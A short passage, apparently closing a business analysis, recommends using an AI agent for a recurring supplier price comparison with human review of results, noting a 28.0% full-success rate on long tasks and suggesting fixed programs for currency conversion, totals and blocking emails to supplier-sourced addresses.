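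The company should use the agent for this task. A person should check the result, because the agent fully succeeded on only 28.0% of single runs on those long tasks. The company can still use small programs for the parts that don't change, such as converting currencies, adding up prices and blocking any email to an address that came from a supplier's website. If the manager starts requesting the same comparison every week, the company can build a program from the agent's recordings and repeat the break-even calculation.
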